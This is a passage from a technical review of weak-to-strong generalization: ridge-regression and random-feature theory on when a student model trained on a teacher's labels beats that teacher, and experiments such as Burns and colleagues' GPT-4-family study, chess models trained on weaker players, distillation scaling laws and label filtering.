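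The student needs far fewer labels than the teacher did. With 1,000 teacher labels, the noise that acts like random label noise adds about 0.001 · 100/1,000, or 0.0001, to the student's error, which is no larger than its other errors. So about n^(1/2) labels are enough to get the exponent of 2/3.

### The ceiling set by a well-tuned teacher

Someone could have reached the same exponent without a student by giving the teacher a penalty of n^(1/3). Wu and colleagues prove that no student has a better exponent than an optimally tuned teacher. If z is the smaller of z_t and z_s, the student's bias exponent is at most s · z and its variance exponent is at most 1 − z. The smaller of these two is largest when z = 1/(1 + s), and both are then

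s/(1 + s)

which is also the best exponent a teacher can have. The student's only information about the target comes from the teacher's n true labels. A second stage of training can correct a poor choice of penalty, but a well-chosen penalty would have used those labels just as well.

The ceiling applies to the exponent and does not rule out a constant-factor gain. For r up to 1, it equals the minimax exponent, the best that any method can guarantee for targets of this kind. For larger r, ridge regression falls short of the minimax exponent. With α = 2 and r = 2, for example, the best teacher and the best student both have an exponent of 4/5, while the minimax exponent is 8/9.

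Below this ceiling, a student whose penalty and width suit the task can always improve on the exponent of a variance-dominated teacher, even if the teacher's error doesn't fall as its data grow. In the α = 2 example, a teacher with a penalty of 1/n or less fits about as many features as it has examples. Its variance exponent is zero, so its error levels off. A student with n labels from this teacher and a z_s of 1/3 still has an exponent of 2/3.

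This is possible because the useful coefficients can be accurate even when the whole prediction is inaccurate. With a million examples, the errors in a million coefficients add up to an excess error of about 1, but the errors in the first 100 add up to only about 0.0001.

### Bias-dominated teachers

Wu and colleagues use "bias" as is common in random-feature theory, to mean all the error that would remain if the teacher had trained on noise-free labels. When this bias makes up most of the teacher's error, a student can seldom improve the exponent. If the bias comes from features that the teacher does not fit, a coarser student fails to fit those features and others, so its bias is larger.

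The exception is a bias that comes from the teacher's small number of random features. Let the teacher have n^(w_t) random features and the student n^(w_s). For r of at least 1/2, the random choice of the teacher's features adds an error with the exponent

w_t + (α − 1) · z_t

A student can reduce this error, but only under several conditions:

- r is above 1/2.
- The student has more random features than the teacher, by a power of n.
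- The teacher has fewer than n^(1 − α/(1 + s)) random features, and its penalty keeps z_t within a certain range.
- The student has enough labels, and its penalty keeps z_s within a certain range.

For example, take α = 2 and r = 1, which gives s = 4, and let the teacher have n^0.3 random features and a weak penalty, so that z_t is 0.3. With 100,000 examples, the teacher has about 32 features. Its error from unfitted features falls as n^(−1.2), its error from label noise as n^(−0.7) and its error from the random choice of features as n^(−0.6). The last of these falls most slowly, so the teacher's total error falls as n^(−0.6). The student has n labels, n^0.6 random features (1,000 when n is 100,000) and a penalty that makes z_s equal to 0.2. The last column below sets all constants to one.

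| Source of the student's error | Exponent | In the example | Error with n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features the student does not fit | s · z_s | 0.8 | 0.0001 |
| Choice of the student's random features | w_s + (α − 1)z_s | 0.8 | 0.0001 |
| Noise in the true labels | 1 − z_s | 0.8 | 0.0001 |
| Choice of the teacher's random features | w_t + 2αz_t − (α + 1)z_s | 0.9 | 0.00003 |

Three further terms are much smaller, so the student's error falls as n^(−0.8), to about 0.0001, compared with about 0.001 for the teacher. The student also reaches the ceiling, since s/(1 + s) is 0.8.

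The gain arises because each random feature mixes the underlying ones. With only 32 random features, the teacher cannot fit the leading underlying features without also fitting parts of many minor ones. The student has enough random features to separate the leading features from the minor ones, and its penalty suppresses most of the minor ones. This does not depend on label noise, so the exponent can improve even if the teacher trained on perfect labels.

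The conditions rule out two simple cases. If the teacher has very many random features, their random choice adds almost no error for the student to remove. If the student has an unlimited number of teacher labels, its penalty has no effect, and being wider than the teacher makes it fit more finely. Such a student can still reduce the variance from the teacher's label noise, but only if it has fewer random features than the teacher.

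The bias that the student removes is variance under the classical definition, because it differs between teachers with different random features. The average of the 32-feature teacher's predictions over many draws of features and examples would have a squared error that falls as n^(−1.2), so nearly all of this teacher's error is classical variance. Wu and colleagues prove that no student has a better exponent than its teacher when classical squared bias is the largest part of the teacher's error. In this model, a student improves on its teacher's exponent only by removing errors that would differ in another training run.

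### How well the formulas hold

Wu and colleagues simulated the two-stage procedure with 20,000 Gaussian features and averaged the results over 25 runs. They tested a variance-dominated teacher, a bias-dominated teacher without label noise, and an optimally tuned teacher. The variance-dominated teacher's error did not fall with more examples, but a well-tuned student reached the minimax rate. Two of three students improved on the bias-dominated teacher's exponent, and none improved on the optimally tuned teacher's. The measured errors closely matched the predictions.

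They also tested nonlinear random features, on artificial data and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The teacher and student had equal numbers of features and examples, and the teacher's penalty was half the student's. The formulas for the student's error again matched the measurements over ten runs. These experiments varied the number of features and the penalty, so they support the error formulas on real images but do not test the exponents there.

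The exponents are only partly proven for trained models. They describe an approximation called a deterministic equivalent, which replaces a trained model's random error with a fixed number calculated from the features' variances. For the teacher, the approximation is accurate in relative terms, so it remains useful as the error shrinks. For the student, Wu and colleagues bound only the absolute difference. A difference of 0.001 is harmless when the error is 0.1 but not when it is 0.0001. The bound is tight enough to confirm some of the improvements, including cases in which the teacher's error does not fall, but these have exponents close to zero. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the approximation is accurate in relative terms more generally.

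### Regression without a penalty

According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Ildiz and colleagues (2025) found that training on a teacher's labels could lower the error in unpenalized high-dimensional linear regression but could not improve the scaling exponent. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) write in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this analysis compared the student with a model trained directly on true labels, not with its teacher.

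The missing penalty explains the difference in exponents. In Wu and colleagues' formulas, a student with very many features and no penalty has n^(z_s) = n_s, which means it fits every teacher label exactly. Its exponent 1 + g − z_s − z_t then reduces to the teacher's own variance exponent, 1 − z_t. With fewer labels, the fit is coarser, but each fitted feature still has only about one label to average over, so the student reproduces the teacher's noise.

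In the example with a million labels, the penalty lets the student fit 100 features and average each one over many labels. Limiting the width can have the same effect. A student with n labels and only n^(1/3) random features has a z_s of 1/3 without any penalty, and the formulas again give an exponent of 2/3. So the exponent can improve only if something other than the number of labels limits how finely the student fits.

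### A limited number of teacher labels

Without a penalty or a limit on width, a student can still be more accurate than its teacher by a constant factor. Zeinalpour and Najafi show this for a teacher and a student that differ only in their training data. Both use p inputs and choose the smallest coefficients that fit all their labels exactly. The teacher trains on n noisy labels, with n below p, and the student trains on m labels from the teacher.

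If the number of labels m is at least p, the student copies the teacher exactly. With fewer labels, its coefficients are the projection of the teacher's coefficients onto the span of its m inputs. On average, the projection keeps a larger share of the high-variance directions than of the low-variance ones, and the shares add up to m. If the low-variance directions contain more of the teacher's error than of the target, dropping them helps. If all directions have the same variance, the projection shrinks the target and the error equally, and the student cannot improve on its teacher in this way.

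Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the variance of the inputs falls as i^(−α) and that the true coefficients are random and equally large on average. The thresholds depend on α and on the noise variance σ²:

- For α between 1 and 2, any number of labels that is a fixed fraction of p is enough when p is large. If the noise is low, a small fixed number of labels is not enough, and the minimum grows as (1/σ²)^(1/(α − 1)).
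- For α between 2 and about 2.41, m/p must exceed a critical ratio. If the noise is low, no fixed number of labels is enough as p grows.

They checked the predictions by simulation, with 400 inputs, 200 true labels for the teacher and 1,000 repetitions. The last column shows where the simulated gain changed sign.

| α | Noise variance σ² | Student predicted to be more accurate with | Simulated thresholds |
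|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | More than 15 labels | 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | Any number below 400 | None reported |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | More than 34 labels | 38 |
| 2.2 | 2 | Fewer than 4, or more than 28 | 2.5 and 29 |

The last row has two separate ranges. With very noisy teachers, even a student with two or three labels can be more accurate than its teacher, because it predicts little and so copies little of the noise. With somewhat more labels, the student picks up noise faster than it learns the target. In every row, the gain disappears as the number of labels approaches 400.

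Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a teacher with perfect, unlimited labels and a limited number of random features. A share v of the inputs affects the target, and the others are weak background inputs. Let u be the number of student features divided by p, and t the number of teacher features divided by p. The teacher's limited width enters through

Λ = v − t if t is below v, and Λ = (1 − v)(t − v)/(1 − t) if t is above v

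Both the student's width and its number of labels must exceed the number of inputs that affect the target. If the student has fewer labels than features, it is more accurate than its teacher when m/p lies between the two values of

[u + 3v − Λ ± √((u + 3v − Λ)² − 16uv)]/4

If it has more labels than features (and fewer features than inputs), it must satisfy u − v > Λ and

m/p > 2u(u − v)/(u − v − Λ)

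In one of their simulations, 20 of the 400 inputs affected the target, the teacher had 16 random features and the student had 320. The formulas predict that the student is more accurate than the teacher with about 45 to 143 labels or with more than about 649. Between those ranges, the student's error has a double-descent peak at 320 labels. The simulated errors matched the theory closely except near that peak.

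The filtering in this model comes from whichever resource is smaller, labels or width. If labels are the smaller resource, adding too many can hurt the student, whereas if width is smaller, extra labels only make the student's estimates more precise. In both cases the student needs more features than its teacher, which was not necessary when the two models differed only in their data.

### Early stopping

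Training time can also limit how much teacher error a student learns. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) builds on a model introduced by Medvedev and colleagues in 2025. The teacher is a network with a finite number of random features, trained on unlimited noise-free data, so its only limitation is its width. The student is infinitely wide and trains on unlimited teacher labels. It learns the most variable features first, and its training stops before it has learned all of the teacher's errors. If training never stopped, the student would become identical to the teacher.

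In this model, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, if the target has a mean square of 1. To see why, split the target into components with mean squares a_j that add up to 1. Averaged over draws of its random features, the teacher misses a share h_j of component j. Oliveira and Paquette's formula for its error can then be written as

teacher's error = Σ a_j h_j = Σ a_j h_j² + Σ a_j h_j(1 − h_j)

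The first sum on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance between draws of features. Early stopping can filter out the variance, but the squared bias remains however long the student trains. Because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average,

student's error ≥ Σ a_j h_j² ≥ (Σ a_j h_j)² = (teacher's error)²

If the teacher misses 1% of every component, its error is 0.01. Of this, 0.0099 is variance and 0.0001 is squared bias, so the best possible student has an error of 0.0001. The teacher is strongly variance-dominated even though it trained on unlimited data with perfect labels.

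Oliveira and Paquette find that a student can reach this limit, up to a constant factor, when the target is a single spherical harmonic. Spherical harmonics are polynomial patterns on a sphere, grouped by degree, and a network takes longer to learn the higher degrees. For a target of degree 2 on a sphere in d dimensions, a teacher with d³ units has an error of order 1/d, and a student that stops training at the right time has an error of order 1/d². The right time is after the student has learned degree 2 but before it learns the higher degrees, which contain most of the teacher's error.

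Targets with several degrees can make the timing harder. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples in which the target is mostly of degree 2 with a small part of degree 4:

| Teacher's units | Share of the target in degree 4 | Teacher's error | Best student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d³ | Of order 1/d | Of order 1/d | Of order 1/d |
| d⁵ | Of order 1/d⁵ | Of order 1/d³ | Of order 1/d⁵ |

The d³ teacher is too narrow to learn the degree-4 part, and no student can recover it from that teacher's labels. The d⁵ teacher learns both parts. But by the time the student has learned the degree-4 part, it has also copied some of the teacher's degree-4 errors, so its error stays above 1/d⁶, the square of the teacher's error.

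These results also depend on a deterministic equivalent. For ReLU networks, Oliveira and Paquette assume without proof that random features behave like Gaussian ones. Their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

Squaring the error does not contradict the limit that Wu and colleagues found. The early-stopping teacher has the best output weights for its random features, but it may have too few features. An optimally tuned teacher in the ridge-regression model has both enough features and the best penalty.

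### Stronger and better-aligned penalties

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine the choice of penalty in a simpler setting. The teacher and student both use ridge regression, on d independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance. The true coefficients are random, and their squares sum to 1. The amounts of data grow in proportion to d. The teacher trains on n labels with noise variance σ², and its best penalty is σ²d/n when the penalty is added to the mean squared error.

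If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, no student with an ordinary ridge penalty is more accurate than the teacher. Such a student can only shrink the teacher's coefficients further, and they are already small enough. If the teacher's penalty is below the best value, a student with more labels than inputs is more accurate than the teacher as long as its own penalty is positive and not too large. A student with fewer labels than inputs loses part of the target, so it can improve on the teacher only in some cases, and then its penalty must lie between a minimum and a maximum.

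Suppose d is 500, n is 2,000 and σ² is 1. A teacher trained without a penalty has an excess error of about 0.333, all of it variance. A student with unlimited teacher labels and a penalty of 1/3 multiplies each of the teacher's coefficients by 0.75. This cuts the variance to 0.1875 and adds a squared bias of 0.0625, for a total of 0.25. The best-tuned teacher, with a penalty of 0.25, has an error of about 0.236. So the student removes most of the error that the first teacher's lack of a penalty added, but does not beat the best-tuned teacher.

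A student can beat even the best-tuned teacher if it has extra information about the target. Moniri and Hassani model this information as a direction learned in pretraining, along which the student's penalty is much weaker. The closer this direction is to the true coefficients, the more the student gains. If their correlation is 0.98 and the student has unlimited labels from the best-tuned teacher, a student that uses only the learned direction has an error of about 0.09, compared with the teacher's 0.236. In simulations with 2,000 labels for each model, the student beat the best-tuned teacher when the correlation was high, but never when it was low. They ran each simulation only once.

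This result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' ceiling, which applies to a student that learns about the target only from the teacher's labels. Here the student also gets information from the pretrained direction, so its improvement on the teacher doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher was badly tuned.

Moniri and Hassani extend the idea to networks that learn their own features. In their example, the target has an easy part and a hard part. The teacher learns only the easy part, and the student has already learned the hard part in pretraining. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights align with both parts. More training could make the student forget the hard part, because the teacher's labels do not contain it. The theorem covers only this alignment and does not prove that the student's test error is lower.

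### Fine-tuning in few dimensions

A student can also avoid teacher noise by adjusting fewer features. According to Moniri and Hassani, Dong and colleagues study linear regression without a penalty in which both models can express the target almost perfectly. Bias is then negligible, so nearly all of the teacher's error is variance. The student is more accurate when its features have a lower intrinsic dimension, meaning roughly that they vary in fewer independent directions.

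In least squares, the saving depends on how many features the two models share. The earlier teacher fitted 100 features to 1,000 labels and had a variance of 0.1. Suppose a student fits 20 uncorrelated features to 1,000 of that teacher's labels. If the teacher also uses all 20, the student copies the noise in them and has a variance of about 0.02. If the teacher uses only 5 of them, the noise that the student copies has a variance of 0.005. The noise in the teacher's other 95 features acts like random label noise with variance 0.095. The student keeps about 20/1,000 of that, or 0.002, which brings its total variance to about 0.007.

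In this example, the target must depend only on the five shared features, or the student would miss part of it.

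## Experiments with teachers and students in trained networks

A student network can be more accurate than its teacher because it removes mistakes that arose by chance in the teacher's training, or because pretraining gave it knowledge that the teacher lacks. Wu and colleagues showed that, in theory, a suitable student can always improve on the exponent of a poorly tuned, variance-dominated teacher. Experiments on real networks are harder to interpret because most students are pretrained and few researchers train the same kind of teacher more than once.

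### The share of the gap recovered

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on correct labels and used it as the teacher. It labelled new examples, and a larger pretrained model learned from those labels. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct labels, and called its accuracy the ceiling. Their measure of success was

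performance gap recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 90%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, recovers 0%.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students were more accurate than their teachers in nearly every combination, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 language data sets with yes-or-no answers, students recovered over 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher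 and student were similar in size. On the preference labels used for ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

These figures do not show which errors the students removed, because a small model's labels contain both random errors from its training and errors due to its size.

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language data sets by training the student on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's own prediction, with the prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the prediction's weight eventually reached 75%. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's predictions add no outside information, so it probably had much of the necessary knowledge already. But training on rounded predictions can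 also suppress scattered label errors, so this result does not settle the question either.

### Signs of copying

If a student agrees with its teacher on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the teacher is right on 70%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. On all three kinds of task, Burns and colleagues often found that the student's agreement with the teacher was noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy.

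Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, before it had seen every example once. On the language data sets, stopping each run at its most accurate point would have raised the recovered gap by 15 percentage points. Finding that point requires correct labels, though, and stopping based on the teacher's labels gained only about 5 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly advises, based on theory, against training the student too long on a weak teacher's labels.

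The benefit of early stopping fits the theory, but Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from other kinds of regularization. They tried stronger weight decay (which shrinks the network's weights), dropout, and updates restricted to a few directions in each layer, but did not tune these methods fully.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although their greater capacity alone would make more copying likely. This may be because larger models also have better pretrained features, and mistakes that conflict with those features take longer to learn.

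### Label errors of known kinds

Burns and colleagues directly tested the difference between random and systematic errors, using linear classifiers on the SciQ science questions. Each teacher used only some of a language model's features and the student used all of them, so it could copy the teacher exactly. The student was not substantially more accurate than its teacher, and it agreed with the teacher's labels far more often than those labels were correct.

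They then randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third test, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the least-squares calculations predict.

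Experiments on the language data sets compared several sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of errors. In one set the errors were random, and in another they fell on the longest questions. The students' accuracy varied widely between the sets. It often improved throughout training when the errors were random, but students quickly learned the errors on the longest questions.

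They also wrote the teacher's answer into each question, which made copying trivial. The recovered gap fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the student's own predictions added to the target, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, with a wide margin of error. These tests show that a pretrained student does not automatically correct its teacher, and that it learns the teacher's mistakes if they are easy to learn.

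### The pretraining objection

Burns and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the student in these experiments had already learned the task in pretraining, and that the teacher's labels only indicated which task to do. Questions like those in SciQ probably appeared in the pretraining text in some form. On many tasks, the largest models were about as accurate when prompted with just five correctly labelled examples as they were after fine-tuning.

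Another of their experiments supports the objection. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the student's original features had an average accuracy of 72%. The same kind of classifier reached 78% after they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's flawed labels, and 82% after they fine-tuned it on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the network.

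In reply, Burns and colleagues used students that had seen no labels before the teacher's. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right on 56.6% of their test images. The students were linear classifiers on features from DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images, and they trained on 40,000 photographs labelled by AlexNet.

| DINO network | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Gap recovered |
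|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

So a student can improve on its teacher without having seen the answers in pretraining. However, DINO's features still contain knowledge about images that AlexNet lacks, so the experiment does not show that the students only removed accidental errors.

A later experiment shows how much pretrained knowledge can inflate the recovered gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students of up to 14 billion parameters on five multiple-choice data sets and measured their accuracy before training as well. The OLMo 2 students learned from a teacher with 1 billion parameters and the Qwen3 students from one with 0.6 billion. The "filtered labels" are those that a separate network scored as most likely to be correct.

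| Student | Before training | Teacher's labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B (same as teacher) | 43.1% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (same as teacher) | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

By the original measure, OLMo 2 13B recovered 83% of the gap with its teacher's unfiltered labels. But it would have scored 81% without any training, because it was far more accurate than its teacher to begin with. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure the gain from the student's own starting accuracy:

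recovery = (trained student − untrained student)/(ceiling − untrained student)

On this measure, the same student recovered only 12%.

Even the rest of the gain may not have come from correcting the teacher. Qwen3 14B gained 6.6 percentage points from the teacher's unfiltered labels, and Qwen3 0.6B gained the same amount from labels it had produced itself. Since the smaller student started with no more knowledge than its teacher, its gain may have come from averaging out inconsistent answers or from practice with the question format. The larger student could have gained in the same way.

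### Chess models trained on weaker players

Training from scratch avoids the pretraining objection. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data for each network included only games by players below a certain rating, and the network's only input was the text of the game.

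The networks' teachers were many players with different habits. Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise chooses among many weaker moves. A network that reproduces these frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time.

A setting called temperature controls how a network chooses moves from its predicted probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities. Near 0, it nearly always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that matches the players' average move probabilities cannot outperform the best player at a temperature of 1, but can at a low temperature if the majority's choices are better than any single player's.

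The experimental results were consistent with this. At a temperature of 0.001, networks trained on games by players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 both reached ratings of around 1,500. For the below-1,000 network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of the chess program Stockfish from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points, and most of that gain came from large improvements in a few positions.

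The network trained on players rated below 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were less varied, so a majority vote removed fewer of them. In about 3,000 common positions from each data set, mostly from openings and endgames, the stronger groups did choose from a narrower range of moves. But we would also expect all three results if a network of this size, playing without being given the board position, could not get much beyond a rating of 1,500. Training larger networks on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

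This is the clearest evidence that a trained network can average out mistakes that differ between its sources. It does not distinguish the players' random slips from their personal habits, because a vote removes both. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their networks remove errors, not that they find ideas a human expert could not.

### Distillation with more and more teacher labels

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, varied the amount of teacher-labelled data on a large scale, using language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters as teachers and students. The students trained from scratch to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary web text. The loss was the students' cross-entropy against the actual text.

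Busbridge and colleagues found that students larger than their teachers could reach a lower loss than the teacher, given enough training, with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters. Later work cites the experiment for the claim that further teacher labels eventually remove this advantage. The paper does report that, in training runs with 8 to 512 billion tokens, the student's loss rose again towards the teacher's once there were enough tokens. Busbridge and colleagues explain the rise with the copying argument, since a student larger than its teacher can express the teacher's function.

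The evidence for the claim is in the training runs and not in the scaling law fitted to them. The law has the form

student's loss = teacher's loss + K · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and K is a positive factor that depends on both models. The second term is always positive, so the formula can never give the student a lower loss than its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also chose this form so that the loss of an ideal student with unlimited data would equal the teacher's.

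The students had no earlier pretraining and no labels except the teacher's, so their temporary advantage must come from failing to learn some of the teacher's errors. The experiment does not show whether these errors were specific to that teacher's training or shared by all teachers of that size. Testing that would require training several teachers of the same size on different text.

Busbridge and colleagues also compared the teacher's labels with the actual text, and this comparison fits the two regimes well. A text shows only one of several possible next tokens, so it is a noisy label that is right on average. The teacher's probabilities have less of this noise but include the teacher's fixed errors. Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.5 and the teacher's estimate is 0.55, which gives a squared error of 0.0025. The share of n texts in which that token comes next has an expected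 squared error of 0.25/n, so it is the better estimate when n exceeds 100.

In the experiments, too, students learned better from a teacher's labels than from actual text when tokens were limited, but worse when tokens were plentiful. In one comparison, each student trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A student with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher than with actual text. A student with 1.82 billion parameters, which trained on about nine times as many tokens, did better only with some of the strongest teachers.

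In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse, because the student could no longer match it closely. Otherwise, the teacher's loss was enough to predict the student's loss, whatever the teacher's size. In the tests with artificial labels, however, labels of equal accuracy led to very different students. The results may differ because the artificial labels were designed to have different errors, while Busbridge and colleagues' teachers probably made similar errors, since they had similar designs and learned from the same kind of text.

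### Filtering the teacher's labels

Another approach is to remove wrong labels before training the student. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident in. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right but stopped helping at 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead trained a small network that used the teacher's internal activity as it finished its answer to predict whether each label was correct. They trained this filter on a separate data set with known answers. For the multiple-choice questions, they trained it on one standard test and applied it to five others, where about 98% of the labels it kept were correct. Students trained on those labels did about as well as students trained on correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant in five of eight comparisons, and in one the students trained on filtered labels did significantly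 better.

A second filter kept only examples on which two teachers agreed. It should remove mistakes that differ between teachers but leave the ones they share. It raised OLMo 2 13B's accuracy from 74.7% to 76.7% but slightly lowered Qwen3 14B's, from 86.0% to 85.1%. The trained filter, which can also learn to detect shared mistakes, did better than the agreement filter for all eight students. Shared mistakes may explain the difference, but the two filters also kept different questions.

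The chess-puzzle experiments separate the effect of correct labels from the effect of choosing examples. The teacher, Qwen3 0.6B, solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. These are the shares its students solved:

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels, random puzzles | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Teacher's labels, puzzles of matched difficulty | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
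| Teacher's labels, filtered | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Official answers, same filtered puzzles | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Official answers, no filter | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

The largest student reached 44.1% accuracy when trained on filtered labels and 39.9% when trained on the official answers. Most of that difference came from the choice of puzzles, since training on the official answers to the same filtered puzzles gave 43.6%. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but their difficulty does not explain the largest student's gain, because training on teacher labels for puzzles of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%.

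Replacing the 4.7% of filtered labels that differed from the official answers made the students slightly worse. Some of the official answers were probably not the best moves, since Stockfish often rated the teacher's moves higher.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained a chain of models, each labelling puzzles for the next larger one. With filtering, the final 14-billion-parameter student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when trained directly by the smallest model. Without filtering, the chain raised accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.1%. Burns and colleagues had found a clearer benefit from an unfiltered chain on their own chess puzzles, especially for larger students, but only small gains on language tasks and none on preference labels.

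The filter had learned from correct labels what the teacher's mistakes look like, so its success does not show that students can correct systematic errors by themselves. It also worked less well when moved to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

The mathematics test was less informative. Qwen3 8B was trained by reinforcement learning on the answers of a teacher that solved only 4.3% of problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. The student's score on those problems rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with unfiltered labels, 26.6% with filtered labels and 27.4% with correct labels. Label quality made so little difference that much of the gain probably came from the training itself. Even random rewards had greatly improved an earlier Qwen model on mathematics.

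### Teachers and students that make different mistakes

If a student gains from knowledge that its teacher lacks, the two models should disagree more when the gain is large. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of language models on 15 data sets. They measured how similar two models are by

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each picks according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models would give the same answer if they had the same average probabilities of being correct as these two. For example, if each question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.9, the expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.81. An observed agreement of 0.90 then gives a similarity of about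 0.46.

Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers (p < 0.01). Goel and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has learned some things the other has not.

However, random mistakes would also make two models less similar. Two models whose mistakes are independent have a similarity of about zero, whether or not either has learned anything the other hasn't. The student's pretraining may also help most on the tasks where the models differ most. The result is good evidence that shared mistakes limit a student's gain, but weaker evidence about where the gain comes from.

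### Comparing the designs

What an experiment can show about the source of a gain depends on what the student had learned before training and how much the researchers knew about the label errors. In the table, "mixed" errors are those made by trained models. They can include both random errors from training and mistakes that similar models share.

| Experiment | Student's other knowledge | Label errors | Likely source of the gain |
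|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, flipped labels | Pretraining | Random | Averaging out random errors |
| Burns and colleagues, language-model teachers | Pretraining | Mixed | Unclear |
| Burns and colleagues, AlexNet | Features from unlabelled images | Mixed | Unclear |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Human mistakes, from many players | Averaging out mistakes that differ between players |
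| Busbridge and colleagues | None | Mixed | Failing to learn some teacher errors, of unknown kind |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, trained filter | Pretraining, and correct labels used by the filter | Mixed | Removal of wrong labels, and choice of examples |
| Goel and colleagues | Pretraining | Mixed | Unclear |

Training several teachers of the same design on separate samples and averaging their labels would make the unclear cases easier to interpret. Suppose each teacher has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, so the average of many teachers has an error of 0.04. If a student trained by one teacher has an error of 0.05, removing variance could account for its whole gain. If the student's error is 0.02, it must also have avoided mistakes that all the teachers share, either because it had better information than they did or because it could not represent those mistakes.
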